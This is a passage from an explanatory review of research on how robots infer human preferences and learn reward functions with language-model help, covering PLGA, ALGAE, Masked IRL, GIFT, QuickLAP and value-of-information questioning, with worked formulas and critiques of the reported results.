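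More recent models are still worse at inferring a preference than at acting on one. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with 290 household preferences, and its current version includes models from 2026. Each model gets three demonstrations and a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple", then writes a plan, which is scored by the number of edits needed to turn it into the correct one. For preferences about how to handle or store things, GPT-5.5's plans needed an average of 6.07 edits when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 2.41 when it first put the preference into words, and 0.14 when the researchers supplied the correct preference.

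These results support stating the preference before using it, as PLGA does. They also suggest that guessing the preference is the weak point, even with newer models and a complete record of the user's actions. GPT-4 had less information in PLGA, since its prompt contained only the two starting scenes and the fact that the trajectories differed.

### The drill and the laptop

Peng's teams tested LGA and PLGA on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. For LGA, a person steered the robot through one demonstration per task, such as throwing away a soda can, and it later had to do the same with a water bottle. In the PLGA demonstrations, the robot walked directly to the bin past a shirt but went around a drill. When Peng and colleagues replaced the shirt and drill with trousers and a laptop, the robot walked across the trousers and avoided the laptop, although no demonstration had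 included a laptop.

This is the generalization PLGA is meant to provide, but the paper reports only that the robot completed its tasks "consistently", without counting attempts or successes. The choice of objects also makes it unclear which preference the robot inferred. A laptop is electronic, but it is also hard, valuable and easy to trip over, while trousers are perhaps easy to trip over but have none of the other properties. A robot that had learned to avoid hard objects rather than electronics would have passed the same test. Testing it with a ceramic bowl on the floor, which is hard but not electronic, would have distinguished these two explanations.

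Most failures in both sets of trials came from captioning, when the software detected an object but could not describe it well. In MIT News' *Natural language boosts LLM performance in coding, planning, and robotics*, Peng said that with captions, language models can "essentially build important world knowledge for a robot". But if the software labels a laptop as a tray, GPT-4 would leave it out of the mask for "avoid electronics", and the robot might walk over it. The robot also planned all its actions from the first image, so it could not react to anything that appeared on the way.

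Captions also limit which features the methods can use. Peng and colleagues note that LGA requires features that software can pick out in an image and people can express in language, and that relative position is hard to capture this way. In the PLGA paper they add that the method uses the fact that behaviour changed but not how it changed. GPT-4 is never told whether the user went around the drill or stopped to pick it up, or how much distance they kept. The demonstrations still teach the policy which way to go, but details of the route could help distinguish a wish to protect the drill from a wish to avoid tripping. For future work, the researchers propose using full trajectories, applying the approach to reward functions, and updating a preference over repeated interactions.

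## Finding the features missing from a reward (late 2024 to 2026)

Peng, Li and colleagues presented ALGAE in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* at the robot learning conference CoRL in November 2024. ALGAE adds the full trajectories and repeated updates that PLGA lacked. It shows a language model the robot's planned movement beside the person's and repeats the comparison until the two match.

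ALGAE also learns a reward function instead of a policy, so the robot can plan the movement that the function scores highest and compare it with what the owner did. If the two differ, the function either weighs its features wrongly or is missing a feature.

### From weights to probabilities

The reward of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum of its features:

R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + θₚφₚ(τ)

Each φ is a feature added up over all the states in the trajectory, and each θ is its weight. Learning the weights from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. ALGAE uses the maximum-entropy version, which assumes that people usually act well but sometimes make mistakes:

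p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

The sum runs over all possible trajectories τ′. For a real arm, the sum is an integral, which the software approximates by sampling. A trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so one that scores 2 points more than another is about 7.4 times as likely. Training picks the weights that make the owner's demonstrations most probable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an arm can carry coffee along three routes and the owner demonstrates the middle one.

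| Route | Total distance to goal | Passes over laptop | Probability, distance only | Probability, both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 10 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Around the laptop | 12 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| A longer way around | 14 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

If distance is the only feature, a negative weight makes the first route most likely and a positive weight makes the last most likely. A weight of zero gives the owner's route its highest possible probability, one third. More demonstrations of the same route would not change this. If the robot also has a feature for passing over the laptop, weights of −1 for distance and −5 for the laptop raise the probability to 0.84.

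### The loop

ALGAE starts with distance to the goal as its only feature. It fits that feature's weight, plans the best trajectory and picks one of the owner's demonstrations for comparison. The plan might, for example, take the coffee straight over the laptop. ALGAE sends GPT-4o the demonstration, labelled correct, and the plan, labelled incorrect, along with the positions of the objects and its existing features. It prompts GPT-4o for one new feature that explains the difference.

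GPT-4o might propose the horizontal distance between the gripper and the laptop. The system then prompts GPT-4o for code to compute this distance from the recorded positions, adds the feature to the list and refits all the weights. If the new plan avoids the laptop but tips the cup, the next round can add the cup's tilt. The loop ends when the plan is close enough to the demonstration.

Writing features as code lets a linear reward capture preferences that depend on a combination of measurements. If someone minds tilt only when the mug is full, a program can multiply tilt by fullness and return the product as a single feature, as long as the robot can measure fullness.

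ALGAE's loop never removes a feature. If GPT-4o proposes an irrelevant feature, training may give that feature little weight, but with few demonstrations, training could also pick up a spurious correlation. The prompt requests a confidence level from GPT-4o, but the published algorithm doesn't use it, so ALGAE has no equivalent of PLGA's entropy rule for deciding when to consult the user.

### How well it recovered one missing feature

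The simulated tests covered seven features. In three small grid worlds, an agent had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or go to water. For the other four features, a robot arm carried a coffee cup and had to keep away from a laptop, stay close to the table, hold the cup upright or keep away from a person. The test scenes changed either the goal or the location of the relevant object. Each result covers five test scenarios and three random seeds. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible trajectory under the true reward to 1 for the best.

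Peng and colleagues compared ALGAE with a reward learned from the full state, with features that GPT-4o listed all at once, and with a complete reward, weights included, that GPT-4o proposed. These are the scores with new goals:

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Prompted reward | Prompted features | Full state | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
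| Lava | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Water | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Cup orientation | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Learning from the full state did worse than choosing a trajectory at random on five of the seven features, so the prompted methods are a much better test of ALGAE. ALGAE had the higher average on six features, but the standard errors for table height (0.12 for ALGAE and 0.16 for the prompted features) are large enough that chance could explain the difference on that feature.

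The prompted reward, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing a demonstration, did at least as well as ALGAE on distance to the person. It scored 0.67 with new goals, against ALGAE's 0.66, and both scored 0.53 when the person's location changed. These scores, from the paper's own table, are an exception to its claim that ALGAE did better "across all features". The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o named the right feature, so it is unclear whether ALGAE's lower scores on the arm came from wrong features, faulty code or badly fitted weights.

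The prompt for the arm also made the search easier. It listed the person and the laptop as the objects in the scene, gave the height of the tabletop and included a hint that the robot's position and orientation might matter. These details cover all four features that GPT-4o had to find.

### Several features, and a real robot

In two further tests, the reward lacked two features at once. The grid world's reward was missing water and a dinosaur, and the arm's was missing the laptop and the cup's orientation. ALGAE's reward improved over three rounds. The prompted methods' rewards did not improve, since those methods query the model only at the start.

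The team then tried ALGAE on Spot, the robot from the LGA and PLGA trials. A person steered it through three demonstrations of each task. To fetch a watering can, it had to stand at the right distance for a good grip. To water a plant, it had to raise its hand to the right height above the pot. When it threw away a wet rag, it had to keep the rag from dripping on a textbook. After the demonstrations, the researchers moved the can or the textbook, or changed the height of the pot.

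ALGAE beat the prompted reward on these tasks, by a larger margin than in simulation. The room also contained objects such as an apple and a towel, and the prompted rewards included the robot's position relative to everything in the room. This supports the idea that contrasting two trajectories helps a language model leave out irrelevant objects. But the test was small, with three scenarios per task, and the researchers restricted the robot to safe zones so that a bad reward could not cause a drastic mistake.

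### Does it work without human input?

According to the abstract, ALGAE can recognize that features are missing and define them "without any human input". People still provide the demonstrations, so this can only apply to the later steps. The claim is accurate for naming a feature and writing its code, but the experiments don't support it for recognizing that a feature is missing.

The simulated system decided whether to stop by measuring the distance between the planned and demonstrated trajectories in the true feature space, so it relied on the features that ALGAE was supposed to discover. A robot in a home has no access to those features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that ideally a person would judge whether the robot is behaving as desired. That is a reasonable solution, but the user would again have to answer a question in every round, much as in DFA.

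Automatic alternatives also have problems. Comparing only the features the robot already has could miss the difference that matters. Comparing raw positions could keep the loop running because the owner's hand wobbled, and each extra round would add a feature. The loop could also stop when a new feature no longer makes held-out demonstrations more probable, but this would take more than the three demonstrations per task that Spot received.

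Like PLGA, ALGAE depends on the language model's priors. Peng and colleagues warn that the method works only when these priors match the behaviour the person wants.

### A softer mask

After ALGAE, Peng worked on language models instead of robots. Peng left Anthropic, which was training its model to work autonomously, and told the New York Times why: "I think of machines and humans as complementary" (quoted by Landymore in *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood*). Bobu's lab continued the work on rewards.

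Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, return to LGA's idea of a mask but apply it to reward learning. Unlike LGA, Masked IRL keeps the full input and adds a penalty during training:

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here r is the reward for a state s, given the user's instruction, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with random noise added to its j-th number. The mask value m_j is 1 if GPT-4o labels that number relevant and 0 if not. The penalty grows when noise in a number labeled irrelevant changes the reward. If GPT-4o wrongly labels a number irrelevant, the reward can still depend on it when the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence that it matters.

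The tests used a robot arm handing over a coffee mug, with 242 possible combinations of preferences. The abstract reports gains of up to 15% with up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that learn rewards from instructions. The experiments section gives 4.7 as the average ratio, not the maximum, and does not include the 15% figure. A version that deleted the masked numbers needed at most 33% more data than Masked IRL, so much of the saving probably comes from having a mask at all. But deletion did poorly with GPT-4o's imperfect masks, while Masked IRL's softer penalty still worked well.

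Masked IRL also borrows ALGAE's contrast to interpret vague instructions. If the user says only "stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the user was avoiding. Its clarifications included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time. The clarifications raised the masks' precision, the share of selected numbers that were relevant, from 0.53 to 0.71. Recall, the share of relevant numbers that the masks selected, fell from 0.91 to 0.88, which could be noise.

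With clarified instructions, Masked IRL picked the better of two trajectories 21.4% more often than the older method did with vague ones. This somewhat overstates the method's performance, because Hwang and colleagues ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate round, a choice that required knowing the right answers.

### Carrying a reward over to new objects

A reward can have the right features for its training scenes and still fail when the objects are new. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) give the example of a person who packs a paintbrush for an art class and later wants the robot to pack modelling clay. As in ALGAE, GPT-4o contrasts the person's demonstrations with other trajectories, but it returns a general intent, such as "pack art supplies", instead of a feature. When the robot meets a new object, such as the clay, GPT-4o classifies it by whether it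 serves that intent. If it does, the system treats it as a paintbrush and applies the old reward without retraining. Otherwise, the system treats it as a distractor.

In simulations with over 50 unfamiliar objects, GIFT predicted which of two trajectories the person would prefer. It was more accurate than methods based on visual similarity, similar wording or a language model that wasn't given the intent. It beat the next best method by 20% for packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% for carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The method based on similar wording, for example, wrongly grouped the paintbrush with a toothbrush.

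GIFT then depends on stating the intent at the right level of generality. "Set aside painting supplies", for example, would exclude the clay. Amin and colleagues measured how close the wording of the inferred intents was to that of the correct ones, and found it closer than a generic sentence about moving objects. This test is easy to pass, because "art supplies" and "painting supplies" are close in wording even though they lead to different decisions about the clay. The researchers acknowledge that the level of abstraction can vary unpredictably and that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when it is uncertain.

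### Corrections in words and movements

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward while the robot is working. It assumes that the features are already known and only their weights are uncertain, so it does not replace ALGAE's search. It addresses a difficulty with physical corrections, which is that each one changes several features at once. A driver who steers away from traffic cones also leaves the centre of the lane, and a robot that learns from steering alone may infer that the driver dislikes the centre.

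If the driver also says "stay away from the cones", a language model marks which features the remark concerns, proposes a change μ to each weight and gives its confidence. The update for one weight is

new θ = old θ + [σ² / (Λσ² + 1)] · ΔΦ + [1 / (Λσ² + 1)] · μ

where ΔΦ is how much the correction changed the feature. The uncertainty σ² is small when the model is confident about the words, and Λ is large for features the driver did not mention, which keeps their weights nearly fixed. With Λ at 1 and σ² at 0.1, the formula multiplies the model's proposal by 0.91 and the physical correction by 0.09. If the remark is vague and σ² rises to 9, the factors are 0.1 and 0.9.

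The abstract reports over 70% less error than the alternatives. That fits the result for a driving scene with a cone and a puddle, where the error was 0.076, compared with 0.303 for the better of the two alternatives. For the simulated robot arm, the reduction was about 56%. In simulation, a variant that left the physical correction out of the formula did about as well as the full method, though its language model still received a description of the correction.

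With 15 non-expert drivers, the full method had significantly lower error than both the language-only variant (p = .015) and physical corrections alone (p = .040). Abi Nader and colleagues note that these drivers often used indirect phrases such as "move to the right lane", which don't name a feature. The drivers also preferred the full method, but did not find it significantly easier to use. They were teaching the car a behaviour the researchers had shown them. Each update took roughly three to six seconds, so it could improve how the car handled the next cone but probably not the current one.

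### When a question is worth asking

PLGA's entropy rule ignores what is at stake. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent should ask only if the answer is likely to improve its decision by more than the question costs the user. Bobu is a co-author, but the agents are language models that play guessing games, diagnose diseases, choose flights and shop online, not robots. The value of a question q is

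VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

V(b) is the expected value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs b. The language model estimates the probability p(y) of each possible answer y and the beliefs b_y that would follow. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a set threshold, and otherwise acts.

Suppose the right action is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing, each candidate preference calls for a different action, and the user's answer would reveal which preference is correct. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, acting now is worth 5.1 on average, so asking adds 4.9. If one candidate has 0.7 and six others have 0.05 each, asking adds only 3. Under PLGA's rule, the robot asks only in the second case, even though asking adds more in the first. The new rule also keeps the robot from asking questions that wouldn't change its action. If "avoid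 electronics" and "avoid sharp objects" both send the robot around the drill, the answer has no value for that trip. It would have value later, when there is a laptop on the floor, but the calculation covers only the current decision.

Dong and colleagues found that their rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one set of guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 when the penalty for each question was 0.05, but 1.38 against 2.28 when the penalty was 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. It must have kept asking questions whose penalty outweighed their benefit, perhaps because the model overestimated how much the answers would help.

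The researchers call the method parameter-free because it needs no confidence threshold, but someone still has to decide how much to penalize each question and how to value each outcome. That is harder for a scratched laptop than for a guessing game. The method also applies the same penalty to every question, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than the first. The agents chose from a predefined set of questions, so the experiments tested whether they could decide when to ask, but not whether a model can come up with the right question.
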